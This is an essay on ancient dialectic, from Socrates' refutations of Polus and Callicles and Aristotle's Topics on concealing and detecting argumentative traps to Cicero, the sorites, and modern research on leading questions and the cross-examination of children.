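The classicist Gregory Vlastos argued in "Was Polus Refuted?" (1967) that the first of these refutations is a fallacy. Pakaluk (2005), a blog post of the same title, explains why. Anything painful must be painful to someone. When Socrates explains why people call a body beautiful, he mentions the pleasure it gives to those who look at it (474d). By the same reasoning, a shameful deed would be one that pains those who look on. But when he asks whether doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, he asks about the wrongdoer and the victim. He never rules out that doing wrong is more painful to onlookers, though his conclusion depends on it.

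According to Vlastos, Socrates cannot repair the argument by using one meaning of "painful" throughout. If it always means painful to onlookers, it is no longer obvious that doing wrong isn't more painful than suffering it, because people who hear about a murder may well find the murderer harder to contemplate than his victim. If it always means painful to those involved, the account of fine things is false, since a beautiful colour gives no pleasure to itself.

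Calling something "bad" also leaves open whom it is bad for. Polus might call wrongdoing shameful because it is bad for the victim or the city. He could then agree that it is worse than suffering wrong in that sense and still have no reason of his own to avoid it. Socrates needs it to be worse for the wrongdoer, because he goes on to ask whether Polus would choose the greater evil for himself.

Pakaluk also objects that Socrates has shown, at most, that someone who commits a wrong is worse off than the victim of that same wrong, as a thief is worse off than the man he robs. Socrates has not shown that telling a slight lie is worse than being murdered, and Pakaluk thinks he needs a claim that strong.

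Some readers defend the argument. One who replied to Pakaluk's post takes the pain to be the wrongdoer's own throughout. On this reading, the shame a man feels at having wronged someone hurts less than being wronged, so if doing wrong is still more shameful, it must be because it is worse. This version is valid, but Polus accepted the account of the fine after hearing examples about bodies, colours and tunes, which do not support this reading. Another reader, D. Levy, thinks the ambiguity is too obvious for Socrates to have missed, since Socrates himself brings in the onlookers. Levy says that when we call a deed ugly, we mean both that it repels us and that the doer has degraded himself, and that Socrates may want us to ask how we get from one to the other. Levy concedes that Socrates is defending justice without having said what it is, which is close to the fault Socrates found in Polus'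 praise of rhetoric.

Six days after his first post, Pakaluk (2005) decided that Vlastos was wrong and that the argument does not depend on a double meaning. He thinks anyone who resists the argument has to reject a premise, as Callicles does. Callicles says that doing wrong is more shameful only by convention. He also holds that "good" means no more than "pleasant", so usefulness and pleasure would no longer be separate reasons for calling a thing fine.

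It matters to the answerer which side of this disagreement is right. If Pakaluk is right, Polus accepted something false and could have refused it. If Vlastos is right, every answer Polus gave may have been true in the sense he meant, and he was misled anyway. Socrates' mention of onlookers at 474d seems to me to favour Vlastos, at least for the argument as Polus heard it. A defender can repair the argument, but only by settling whose pain and whose harm it concerns, and Socrates never asked Polus that.

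### Protests from the people who answer

Callicles' charge that Socrates switches between nature and convention also concerns a double meaning, this time in the word "shameful". He says Polus meant that doing wrong is shameful by convention, but Socrates treated him as meaning shameful by nature, where the worse thing is always the more shameful. If the weak invented conventional justice to protect themselves, as Callicles holds, people condemn wrongdoing because it is bad for them, whether or not it is bad for the wrongdoer. Callicles has in effect answered a question Polus failed to ask, which is whom the wrong is bad for. A reader can dislike Callicles' politics and still think Polus should have asked it.

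Protagoras protests that Socrates has misremembered his concession (350c-d). He granted that the courageous are bold, but Socrates used the claim in the other direction. Nobody had asked Protagoras whether the bold are courageous, and he would have answered that not all of them are. The two claims are as different as "all doctors are educated" and "all educated people are doctors". But the question he had answered, in Jowett's translation, was who the courageous are, and whether they are not the bold. Someone who says yes to that may mean that courageous men are among the bold, or that the two groups are the same. Both the question and a one-word answer were too short to settle which.

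In Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates questions Theaetetus, a gifted boy, about the idea that knowledge is perception, which he connects with Protagoras' doctrine that each person is the measure of what is. He asks whether someone can remember a thing and at the same time not know it. Theaetetus says this is impossible, which is a problem for the doctrine, since people remember things they no longer perceive. Protagoras is dead, so Socrates gives the speech he thinks Protagoras would have made to protest against this questioning (166a-168c).

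This imagined Protagoras says that Socrates frightened a little boy, who said no because he could not foresee where the answer would lead, and then used that answer to ridicule Protagoras in his absence. He argues that if an answerer is refuted after giving the replies Protagoras would have given, Protagoras is refuted too, but if the replies are different, only the answerer is refuted. He adds that Protagoras would readily have granted that the same person can know and not know the same thing.

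He does not object to questions, and says that an intelligent person should choose them before any other method. But he asks the questioner to keep contests separate from serious discussion. The questioner may trip up his opponent as often as he can in a contest, but in a discussion he must help the other man back on his feet and point out only the slips that come from the man himself or from the company he has kept. People questioned in this second way will blame themselves for their confusion and take refuge in philosophy, while those who are not will grow up hating it.

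Socrates gives way, and has an older man, Theodorus, take the boy Theaetetus's place so that nobody can accuse them of testing the doctrine on children. Long (2023), in *The Sophists' Detractors and Plato's Representation of Socrates*, describes this as self-criticism through which Socrates works towards a fairer hearing for the theory and a more rigorous refutation of it. Theodorus doubts that the change is necessary, since Theaetetus would follow the argument better than many men with long beards. Theaetetus was clever enough to follow it, but he could not see where the question was leading, and he had no stake in the doctrine that would have made him look.

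### Saying yes without believing it

Callicles, by contrast, grants Socrates nearly everything while believing almost none of it. At 495a he says that pleasure and the good are the same, but admits he is saying so to be consistent. Socrates objects that this breaks their agreement to say what they think, and Callicles retorts that Socrates is doing the same. When Callicles later complains about Socrates' petty little questions, Gorgias begs him to keep answering for the others' sake and assures him that his reputation is not at stake (497b).

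Socrates' questions lead Callicles to the absurd result that a coward, who feels more relief than a brave man when the enemy leaves, is at least as good as the brave man. Callicles replies at 499b that he has been conceding points in jest, that Socrates clings to them like a child, and that of course everyone thinks some pleasures better than others. From then on he barely takes part. At 501c he agrees to finish sooner and please Gorgias. At 505c he says he has not been paying attention, and he soon suggests that Socrates answer his own questions, which Socrates does for several pages. At 513c he says that Socrates' words somehow seem good to him but that, like most people, he is not quite convinced.

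Klosko's *Rational Persuasion in Plato's Political Theory* (1986) explains why the questioning fails with such a man. Socrates wants to change how people live, and for that he needs them to want the examination, trust him, say what they believe, be able to follow the logic and care about being consistent. Klosko thinks many people cannot meet these demands, and he considers this a great weakness of the elenchus as a means of moral reform. His example of success comes from the *Alcibiades I*, a dialogue of disputed authorship, in which the young Alcibiades loses his confidence under questioning and resolves to change.

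Klosko also quotes the scholar Richard Robinson, who says that Socrates' follow-up questions are less like requests for information than "demands for an assent that cannot very well be withheld". If that is right, Socrates learns little from a yes about what the answerer believes. Callicles shows how a person can avoid being steered by giving answers he does not mean, but this also makes it impossible for Socrates to correct him where he is wrong.

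### What many small risks add up to

Adeimantus' idea of little errors that accumulate has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that someone grants twenty points, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, and that the chances are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

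0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

It is reasonable to grant a point that is 95 per cent likely to be true, but someone who grants fourteen such points, each independent of the others, has probably granted at least one falsehood. If each point is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that twenty are all true is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and it takes sixty-nine before at least one is probably false.

If the conclusion follows from the twenty points, its probability is at least 36 per cent. It may be higher, because a conclusion can be true on other grounds even when one of the reasons given for it is false. Doing wrong may be worse than suffering it, for example, even if Socrates' argument for this is flawed.

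In an elenchus, the answerer's thesis and his concessions cannot all be true, so the probability of the thesis and the probability that every concession is true cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If his twenty concessions have a 36 per cent chance of all being true, he can remain up to 64 per cent confident in his thesis without contradicting himself. If each of the twenty is 99 per cent likely, he can be no more than 18 per cent confident. Adeimantus' listeners may therefore be reasonable to keep their opinion after losing an argument, provided that the argument was long and its steps were only fairly safe. They have less excuse after a short argument, since three steps at 95 per cent each leave room for only about 14 per cent confidence in the thesis.

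Independence is a strong assumption. If the twenty points are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true stays at 95 per cent. If no two of them can be false at once, the twenty risks of 5 per cent add up to 100 per cent, so one must be false. Many steps in real arguments also add no risk of error. Of the roughly twenty-five questions Socrates asks Polus, several only restate what Polus has already said.

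The choice of steps matters more than their number. The calculation treats the twenty points as random draws from everything that seems 95 per cent likely. Suppose the answerer finds a hundred statements equally obvious, and five of them are false. If the questioner picks twenty at random, one will be false on average. But a questioner who knows which five are false, and wants a false conclusion, needs only one of them and can surround it with true ones. The answerer is as confident of each step as before, but the chance that all of them are true is now zero. A shorter argument would not protect him, because the questioner can include a false step among three as easily as among twenty.

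Even an honest questioner can mislead someone who agrees to every step. He may be sure of his conclusion and try one route after another until he finds one the answerer accepts throughout. If the conclusion is false and the reasoning valid, at least one step must be false, though neither of them knows which. Socrates told Polus what he would get him to agree to before he asked the first question. A careful questioner who does not mind how the argument ends can also make agreement more likely, by dropping any step that looks doubtful. The answerer cannot tell from the steps alone which kind of questioner he has.

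This arithmetic doesn't cover the fault that Vlastos found. If a word changes its meaning between two questions, every answer can be true and the conclusion can still fail to follow. Aristotle later put this kind of shift first in his list of tricks.

### Taking a concession back

Socrates' remedy is to let people take back what they have agreed to. He offers this to Polus on Gorgias' behalf, and to Protagoras too. When they return to the parts of virtue after the quarrel about the poem, Socrates says he will not hold Protagoras to what he said before, since he may only have been testing him (349c-d). Protagoras drops the claim that all five parts are unlike one another. He now says that four of them are fairly similar and only courage is very different, which is easier to defend. Later, Socrates tells the imaginary ordinary people whose views they are discussing that they may still retract,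 if they can name any good other than pleasure (354e-355a). Protagoras has to answer for them, and he does not think they can.

The right to take back an answer most helps someone who can find the bad step, as Protagoras could. Polus could see that the conclusion was strange, but the fault, if there is one, lay in a remark about beautiful bodies that he had praised, and scholars were still arguing about it more than two thousand years later. When Polus calls the consequences strange, Socrates asks whether they must follow unless someone disproves the premises (480e), which leaves Polus, the weaker debater, to find any mistake.

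Taking back an agreement can also be embarrassing. According to Callicles, Polus lost the argument because he conceded that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. If that is right, Polus could have taken the concession back only by telling a roomful of people that he did not believe it. Callicles, who is not easily embarrassed, does take something back at 499b, and Socrates accuses him of cheating before accepting the change.

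Socrates sometimes puts more weight on concessions than he should, given how he obtained them. At 508e-509a he says that arguments of iron and steel hold his conclusions in place until Callicles or someone bolder can break them. By then Callicles has long stopped answering sincerely, and Socrates has supplied many of the replies himself. Socrates does add that he does not know how these matters stand, but that he has never met anyone who could deny what he says without looking ridiculous.

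Adeimantus claims a broader right than the one Socrates offers. He says that the conclusion conflicts with something he can see, and that this is reason enough to doubt the steps as a group, though he does not say which one was wrong. The arithmetic supports him when there are many steps and the contrary evidence is strong. Anyone could abuse this right to escape any refutation, and Callicles' refusal to be convinced looks much the same from outside. But Adeimantus brings a fact that Socrates can and does examine.

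At 513c-d Socrates suggests another remedy to Callicles, which is to go over the same questions again more thoroughly. A second attempt by another route would show whether the conclusion had depended on one badly chosen word. It would also let Callicles, who now knows where the questions lead, decide what he is willing to grant. Callicles does not take up the offer, and Socrates does most of the talking in the rest of the dialogue.

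## What did ancient logicians teach questioners to hide and answerers to watch for?

Polus lost his argument without being able to say which answer had led to his defeat. In the following century, Aristotle's *Topics* gave advice to both sides in arguments by question and answer. In its eighth book, he explained how a questioner can keep the answerer from seeing where the questions are leading. In the companion work, *On Sophistical Refutations*, he examined arguments that look like refutations but are not.

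Aristotle (384–322 BC) claimed that he had no model to follow. He complained that earlier teachers of argument only gave students finished dialogues to memorize. *Topica*, a chapter by the nineteenth-century historian George Grote, retells his comparison of these teachers to a man who promises to teach how to make feet comfortable and then hands out ready-made shoes.

### The rules of the exchange

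Aristotle's form of short answering was stricter than Socrates'. The answerer states a thesis, and the questioner, using only questions, tries to get him to accept the premises of an argument that it is false. Each question must be answerable with yes or no, so the questioner may not ask "What is man?" but may offer a definition and ask whether the answerer accepts it. Aristotle says the questioner's business is to make the answerer state the most extravagant paradoxes that follow from his thesis. If that happens, the answerer should make it appear that the thesis is at fault and not his defence of it.

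The answerer need not believe his thesis. Someone defending Heraclitus' opinion that good and evil are the same should not grant that one thing cannot have contrary properties at once, because Heraclitus could not have granted it. Instead of requiring sincerity, as Socrates does, Aristotle tells the answerer to decide what to grant by comparing each premise with the conclusion the questioner wants. If most people reject the thesis, they accept the questioner's conclusion, which is its denial, so the answerer should grant only premises that are even more widely accepted. If most people accept the thesis, he can grant even an unpopular premise, as long as people reject it less than they reject the conclusion.

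An answerer who follows this advice always knows what conclusion the questioner wants to reach, since it is the denial of his own thesis. Theaetetus did not have that advantage when Socrates asked him about memory. Even with it, the answerer does not know which steps will lead to the conclusion, and the questioner's skill lies in hiding them.

The route matters so much because a questioner wins by getting the answerer to accept an inference, whether or not it is a good one. Kapantais and Karamanolis, in *The Implicit Commitment to Truth in Dialectical Games*, point out that an answerer with a good record of his own replies could never lose to plain questions. He would simply say no whenever the questioner asked for the opposite of something he had granted. The questioner therefore has to persuade him that the opposite follows from his other concessions.

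The answerer cannot protect himself by refusing everything. Once the questioner has listed several true cases, Aristotle expects the answerer to accept the general rule or produce an exception, and calls him ill-tempered if he does neither. He also advises the questioner to choose claims with no objection "on the surface", because people take a claim to be true when they cannot think of an exception. The questioner therefore benefits from every exception that the answerer fails to think of in time.

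### Hiding the route

Someone reasoning alone wants premises as close to his conclusion as possible. An answerer may refuse those premises, even if they are true and familiar, because he can see what they lead to. Aristotle therefore tells the questioner to start as far from the conclusion as possible. If the questioner needs the answerer to grant that a single branch of knowledge deals with both of two contraries, he should ask whether this holds for opposites in general, since contraries are one kind of opposite.

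Better still, the questioner should ask for the premises that support his own premises, and leave the intermediate conclusions unstated until later. He should also mix the questions for different intermediate conclusions, because the answerer will see the result sooner if related questions come together. If he does this well, listeners will still ask why the final conclusion is true after they hear it.

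A questioner can hide a generalisation by changing its wording. If he asks whether an angry man desires vengeance for an apparent slight, the answerer may think of exceptions, since we get angry with our parents without wanting vengeance on them. If he asks instead whether anger is a desire for vengeance for an apparent slight, the answerer is less likely to think of his parents, but saying yes commits him to the same claim about angry men.

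Other tactics aim to reduce the answerer's suspicion. The questioner can leave it unclear whether he wants a yes or a no, or ask for the point he needs as though it were only an illustration. He can occasionally raise an objection against himself, because people are less suspicious of someone who seems impartial. He can mention that a view is commonly held, since people hesitate to challenge such views. He should never insist, even on a point he needs.

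A questioner should order his questions to suit the answerer's temperament. Most people are wary at the start because they expect him to ask first for what he wants most, so he should leave the crucial point until last. Ill-tempered men readily grant the early questions and become difficult towards the end, so he should ask them for the crucial point first. He should do the same with people who think themselves clever at answering, because they say yes confidently and then complain at the end that the conclusion does not follow.

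Finally, the questioner can pad the argument with steps it does not need. Aristotle compares this to drawing false geometrical figures, where the amount of detail makes the fallacy hard to find. In the next chapter he says that anyone who goes on asking for a long time is a bad inquirer, since reasoning needs only a few premises. The two remarks are consistent only if padding is not part of good inquiry.

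This invented example combines several of these tactics. Suppose an answerer maintains that every citizen should be free to speak in the Assembly. If the questioner asked at once whether a city should silence untrained advisers, the answerer would say no. So the questioner asks these questions instead, and the answerer says yes to each.

1. Would a sensible captain give the helm to a trained pilot rather than to a willing passenger?
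2. Has bad advice ever lost a city a war?
3. Would a city be foolish to appoint a doctor who had never studied medicine?
4. Do amateurs sometimes succeed where experts fail?
5. Do people generally say, all the same, that dangerous work belongs to those who have learned to do it?
6. To finish the comparison with doctors, have some citizens never learned to give advice?

The questioner then announces that some citizens should not be free to speak in the Assembly. His argument needs two premises, that dangerous work is for trained people and that advising a city is dangerous work. The first and third questions support the general rule, and he puts the question about war between them so that the answerer will not connect it with the Assembly. The fourth is an objection against himself, which the argument does not need. He introduces the rule as something people generally say, and presents the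 last point as the end of a comparison. He never asks whether advising a city is dangerous work, but infers it himself.

### Long, fast and angry

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle adds methods that depend on how much an answerer can attend to at once. A questioner can argue at length, because it is hard to keep many things in view, or speak quickly, because people who have fallen behind look ahead less. He can also anger the answerer by making a show of wanting to cheat, because nobody takes proper care of himself when he is agitated. Aristotle also suggests alternating between arguments for and against a claim, so that the answerer has to guard against both at once.

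Keeping each question short does not prevent any of this. A hundred short questions add up to a long argument, and short questions are easier to deliver quickly than speeches. An answerer may be too busy with the current question to think about the next.

The questioner can also make an answer look moderate by setting it beside an extreme one. Aristotle says that a questioner who wants someone to grant that a man should obey his father in everything should ask whether a man should obey his parents in everything or disobey them in everything. A person who feels he has to choose will pick obedience, though he might have rejected it on its own. Placing contraries side by side makes things look bigger or smaller, better or worse. Modern researchers study similar effects of wording in leading questions.

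Some of these tricks involve no question. After the answerer has granted several cases, the questioner can use the general rule as if the answerer had granted that too, and the answerer may believe he did. The questioner can also announce "therefore so-and-so is not true" without having proved anything, which Aristotle calls the most sophistical of all the unfair tricks.

Two of the practices Aristotle describes in chapter 12 are uncomfortably close to Socrates' own. He says that asking many questions, and requiring the answerer to say only what he thinks, creates many chances to draw him into a fallacy or a paradox. He also advises a questioner who wants to do this to claim at first to be asking for information, rather than put a controversial question straight away. Socrates demands sincerity and professes ignorance throughout Plato's early dialogues. Aristotle does not mention Socrates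 here, but he does cite the *Gorgias*, where Callicles accuses Socrates of switching between nature and convention. Aristotle says that the men of old all used this switch to force paradoxes out of people, so it was a recognised trick, whether or not Socrates was guilty of it.

Chapter 12 also lists questions that lead to a paradox whichever way a person answers. One is whether it is better to suffer injustice or to do it, the question on which Socrates refuted Polus. An answerer who says doing wrong is better goes against what people profess to believe, and one who says suffering it is better goes against what they want for themselves. Aristotle thinks people say they would rather live in honest poverty than in dishonourable riches but wish the opposite, so a questioner can always lead them from one opinion to the other.

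### What the answerer can do

According to *The Aristotelian elenchus*, Aristotle studied sham refutations so that readers could recognise and expose them. He advises an answerer to attack his own thesis before the exchange, since the questioner will use the points that tell against it. The answerer should also avoid theses that only a man of bad character would choose, because people will think he means them and hate him. Aristotle's two examples are that pleasure is the good and that doing injustice is better than suffering it. Callicles and Polus defended very similar theses in front of an audience.

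An answerer may always say that he does not understand a question, and he does not have to say yes or no to one with several meanings. If he sees the ambiguity, he should point it out straight away. Aristotle explains that an answerer who draws the distinction only after the questioner has announced his conclusion will seem to be making excuses, and the audience will not know whether he has lost. Many people see the ambiguity but keep quiet because they do not want to seem constantly obstructive. Polus could have asked "painful to whom?", but he would have had to notice in the middle of an argument that "painful" was ambiguous.

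The same goes for double questions. If someone asks whether Coriscus and Callias are at home, "yes" may be true of both men, but Aristotle advises against a single answer because it is "the death of discussion". The answerer would be accepting two questions as one, and on another occasion only one of the men might be at home. Socrates made the same objection when Polus asked whether orators kill and banish whomever they please.

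If the questioner wanders, the answerer can ask how the question relates to the original subject. Aristotle says that people had learned to do this by his time, and that questioners could no longer cheat so easily by raising one topic after another. In the invented example, an answerer who asked this at the second question might have been told that bad advice is dangerous, and seen where the argument was going. The answerer may also grant a point while remarking that it will defeat his thesis, so that the listeners know he granted it knowingly.

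Some of the advice to answerers is dishonest. Aristotle says that where people disagree about a subject, an answerer can change his terminology unnoticed and so make his position irrefutable. He also thinks it is sometimes right to answer contentious people with a solution that looks good, because they only appear to refute anyone.

The defences all require the answerer to see the trick in time, and Aristotle does not think that knowing the theory is enough. Someone may be able to examine an argument and find its fault, yet fail to answer it quickly under questioning, because "what we know, we often do not know in a different context". Speed comes with training. In chapter 18, Aristotle says that it makes a great difference whether a person is solving an argument under questioning: "to foresee traps is difficult, whereas to see them at one's leisure is easier."

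The questions about the Assembly are easier to judge on the page than they would have been in conversation. A reader can compare the second with the fifth and ask whether giving advice is dangerous in the same way as steering a ship. A bad pilot wrecks the ship himself, but a bad adviser does harm only if the Assembly accepts his advice, so the danger may be in the voting, and the argument gives no reason to stop anyone from speaking. An answerer who had said yes six times in a minute would probably have felt that something was wrong without finding it.

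Even time to think does not always help an answerer. Aristotle mentions Zeno's argument that nothing can move, which people found very hard to solve, and says the difficulty is no reason to stop asserting that things move. He is warning answerers that a clever argument against a general rule does not entitle them to reject it, but his point also supports Adeimantus, who thought a person with no reply to Socrates could reasonably keep his opinion.

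### Contest or inquiry?

Scholars disagree about how much of this Aristotle meant for philosophers. He says that philosophers and debaters find their arguments in the same way, but that arranging the questions concerns only the debater, because only he has another person to deal with. He says concealment is purely for controversy, and that he includes it because debate is always against someone. In *On Sophistical Refutations* he adds that the same methods suit contentious argument, because concealment is meant to escape notice and contentious argument is meant to deceive.

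About a century ago, the Aristotle scholar David Ross dismissed all of the *Topics* as the product of a bygone way of thinking that Aristotle's own theory of science had made out of date. Kapantais and Karamanolis report that scholars no longer share this contempt, but that most still agree the work is not mainly about truth. Jacques Brunschwig, who helped revive interest in it, defended its debates as philosophically interesting despite having "no serious concern for truth". Kapantais and Karamanolis find a limited concern for truth in the rules. The players may lie about what they believe, but the questioner can never win unless they can agree that some conclusions follow from some premises. In *Dialectic Science and Persuasion*, Dow goes further, accepting that Aristotle concentrates on training debates but arguing that skill in them is valuable for what it contributes to inquiry.

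Aristotle's remarks on concealment support the narrower view, at least for most of the tactics. Padding an argument to hide a fallacy could not help anyone who wanted the truth. But one tactic, hiding which answer the argument requires, has an honest use. Aristotle says people are more ready to say what they really think when they cannot tell which answer is needed, so an inquirer who wants to know what someone believes has good reason to use it. Socrates often did not bother, and told Polus in advance what he would get him to agree to.

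An answerer cannot easily tell the honest use from the dishonest one. Aristotle classifies an argument as contentious partly by the speaker's motive. Grote objected that the same argument would then be contentious or not depending on whether the speaker is honest. This classification doesn't help a listener who is trying to find out whether the speaker is honest.

### When to stop answering

Aristotle's defences work best when there is a hidden ambiguity or an irrelevant question to point out. Greek logicians also knew of a chain of questions that contained neither, called the sorites, from the Greek for a heap. A questioner asks whether three is few, then whether four is, and keeps adding one. No single addition seems to turn few into many, so an answerer who keeps saying yes will eventually call ten thousand few.

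Chrysippus (c. 280–206 BC), who led the Stoic school in Athens, advised the answerer to fall silent some time before he reached the unclear cases. His logical works are almost entirely lost, but the Roman statesman Cicero reports the advice in his *Academica* (2.92–94), along with a reply from Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC. Carneades said that Chrysippus could rest, or even snore, for all he cared, but somebody would soon wake him and ask whether the next number after the one where he had stopped was many.

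In Cicero's account, the Stoic says he will stop answering in time, as a skilled charioteer reins in his horses before a drop. Cicero replies that he is in difficulty wherever he stops. If he stops at ten, and ten is clearly few, he is refusing to say something he knows, though the Stoics blame the sceptics for withholding assent even on obscure matters. If he waits until the answer is unclear, he has already reached the cases he meant to avoid.

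The objection succeeds against anyone who offers silence as a solution, because Chrysippus has not said which step is false. It is weaker against silence as a protection. A charioteer does not need to know exactly where the cliff begins, and an answerer who stops early gives up only a few true answers. The greater difficulty is recognising the chain. In a sorites the questions are all alike, so the answerer soon sees what is happening. The questions about the Assembly change subject each time, so an answerer would have had no warning to stop.

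Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic and physician who probably wrote in the late second century AD, extended the advice to every argument (*Outlines of Pyrrhonism* 2.252–253). If the Stoics may hold back in the middle of a sorites, he says, then a sceptic who suspects an absurd conclusion may withhold assent from each premise until he has heard the whole argument. He compares this to travellers avoiding a road because it leads to a chasm. An answerer who followed this advice would be a bad partner in Aristotle's exchange, where the questioner needs concessions to continue, but he would judge each step with the conclusion in view, as a reader does.

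### Cicero changes methods

Cicero had to choose between questions and long speeches when he wrote *De Finibus* (45 BC), a set of dialogues about the highest good. In the first book a young friend, Torquatus, gives a long speech defending Epicurus' view that the highest good is pleasure. At the beginning of the second, Cicero declines to lecture in return. He says that Socrates never lectured, but drew out other people's opinions with questions and then responded to their answers. The custom of inviting an audience to name a subject, he says, began with Gorgias.

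By the third century BC this practice had lapsed even in Plato's own school. Blyth, in *Plato's Socrates, Sophistic Antithesis and Scepticism*, notes Cicero's report that Arcesilaus, who became head of the school in about 265 BC, revived it. Later in *De Finibus*, Cicero shows Arcesilaus also giving long speeches to balance the case for a doctrine with a case against it. Both forms were useful to Arcesilaus because he wanted his listeners to find arguments of equal weight on both sides, which would make it easier to withhold assent from either.

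Cicero himself prefers questions (2.3) because a continuous speech is like a torrent. It carries along many things of every kind, but the listener cannot get hold of any of them or hold it back. He thinks it more convenient to stop at each point, find out what the other person grants and denies, and draw the conclusion from his concessions.

Torquatus holds, with Epicurus, that freedom from pain is the greatest pleasure. Cicero asks him whether a man who is not thirsty and mixes honeyed wine for someone else enjoys the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus then asks him to stop the questions (2.17), saying that he had preferred continuous speech from the beginning because he foresaw this kind of dialectical trap. When Cicero asks whether he would rather argue by rhetoric than by dialectic, Torquatus answers that continuous speech belongs to philosophers as well as to orators.

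Cicero gives way, recalling that Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, had compared rhetoric to an open hand and dialectic to a closed fist. He promises to use the rhetoric of philosophers, not of the law courts, and speaks for most of the rest of the book. At the end Torquatus has not changed his mind. He says he could make some reply himself but would rather take the arguments to better prepared people. Cicero guesses that he means their friends Siro and Philodemus, two Epicurean teachers.

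## Does it matter who asks the questions?

Cicero liked questions and Torquatus distrusted them because Cicero was asking and Torquatus was answering. In Plato, the questioner is usually the stronger arguer, as when Socrates questions Polus, Theaetetus or Glaucon. When someone consults a doctor, a lawyer or an AI system, the questioner is the one who knows less. If he adopts Socrates' rule, he takes on Socrates' role without his skill, and the adviser answering him knows much more than Polus did.

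### Four ways to share out the questions

The stronger or the weaker party may ask the questions, the two may take turns, or a third person may ask while someone else listens and judges. These arrangements differ in who sets the agenda, whom the answers commit, and who can hide their aim.

A stronger party who asks the questions has the advantage on all three counts. He picks the subject and the order of the questions, and only the answerer commits himself to any claims. As long as Socrates only asked questions, Polus was the only one who could contradict himself. In the first book of the *Republic* (336c), Thrasymachus complains to Socrates that asking is easier than answering. The questioner can also hide the conclusion he is working toward, which was the purpose of Aristotle's advice on concealment. The Decision Lab's *Why There's No Such Thing as "Just Asking Questions"* explains that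 this is easy to miss because listeners assume that someone who asks a question does not know the answer. A person who does know it can therefore pass off an accusation as curiosity.

When the weaker party asks the questions, he chooses the subject, at least to begin with, and the adviser commits himself by answering. A patient can compare what a doctor told him on Monday with what the doctor says on Friday, and he has conceded nothing that could be used to refute him. He can also hide his aim, for example by asking about two treatments without saying which he prefers. Aristotle noticed that this kind of concealment may get a franker answer. But the adviser can hide an aim too, because every answer leaves something out, and a patient who needs to ask is unlikely to notice what is missing.

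When the parties take turns asking questions, as Socrates proposed to Polus and Protagoras, each sets the agenda for a while, commits himself to answers, and can ask the other why he wants to know. This seems the fairest arrangement, but it doesn't remove a difference in skill, as Protagoras found when he questioned Socrates about Simonides' poem. People and AI systems often end up taking turns without anyone proposing it, since a chatbot may answer a question and then ask one of its own.

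In a courtroom, a lawyer questions a witness and the jurors decide what to believe. The jurors concede nothing and need no skill at asking questions, but they do not control the agenda, which is set by the lawyer or whoever briefs him. In the *Gorgias* (447c-d), Socrates likewise has Chaerephon ask Gorgias who he is, and Chaerephon does not understand the question until Socrates explains that a shoemaker would answer that he was a cobbler. A lawyer cannot hide from the jurors which side he is on, but he can hide from the witness where a question leads. The jurors are therefore listening to a third person ask the questions, while the witness is being questioned by a stronger party.

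### What questioning does to the person who answers

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students short films of car accidents and asked them how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated just over 40 miles an hour on average, and those who read that the cars "contacted" each other estimated just under 32. In a second experiment, with 150 students, they asked a week later whether there had been any broken glass in the film. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said yes, against 7 of the 50 who had read "hit".

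Most of the students in the "smashed" group still remembered correctly that there was no glass. The experiment matters here because the students had no false step to refuse. The suggestion was in one word of a question about speed, and they had no reason to treat that word as a claim.

Cross-examination puts more pressure on the answerer. In a criminal trial, each side's lawyer may question the other side's witnesses, and many lawyers believe that this is the best way to reach the truth and that it cannot harm an honest witness. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews the cross-examination of children. Most of the lawyers' questions are leading, meaning they suggest the answer the lawyer wants. Legal manuals warn against open questions because the witness might say something damaging. They also advise lawyers to take their own witnesses through events in order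 but to approach the other side's witnesses indirectly, much as Aristotle told questioners to mix up their questions.

Two of the reviewers, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, had tested the effect in 2003. They took five- and six-year-old children on a surprise visit to a police station and interviewed them about it six weeks later, ending with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched the video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. She would confirm, for example, that the child remembered trying on handcuffs, and ask some confusing questions about them. Then she would say that she did not think it had happened and that someone had told the child to say so. She took most of her reasons for disbelief from transcripts of real trials.

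Eighty-five per cent of these children changed at least one answer, and 33 per cent changed all four. They were as likely to give up a correct answer as a mistaken one, and by the end their accuracy was no better than guessing, even among the many who had begun with every answer right. A juror who saw one of these children change an answer would have learned nothing about whether the original was true.

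The children's very young age, the long delay or the interviewer's attempts to confuse them might each explain the result. Later experiments tested the first two. Zajac and Hayne repeated the study with nine- and ten-year-olds, who changed fewer answers and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but still changed 43 per cent of their correct answers. In another experiment, children cross-examined within three days of the first interview did as badly as those cross-examined after eight months. O'Neill and Zajac found that a second interview without cross-examination also lowered accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much.

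Cross-examination can make adults less accurate too, although there is less evidence on them. Zajac and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Turtle and Wells, who showed a film of a staged child abduction to adults and to children aged eight and twelve, and questioned them the next day. Every age group was less accurate under cross-examination than under ordinary questioning. Turtle and Wells gave no details of their questions, so it is hard to tell how closely these resembled a lawyer's.

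Aristotle's answerer can defend himself by saying that he does not understand a question, but only if he realises that he does not. Perry and colleagues (1995) questioned children and adolescents about a short video, using either simple wording or the double negatives and multi-part questions common in court. With the simple questions, over 90 per cent of children could tell whether they had understood. When they believed they had understood a courtroom-style question, they were right only 54 per cent of the time.

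Some children seem to have given way without changing their minds. In the experiment that varied the delay, someone who had been on the original visit asked the children the first set of questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. Their concessions, like some of Polus', were poor evidence of what they believed.

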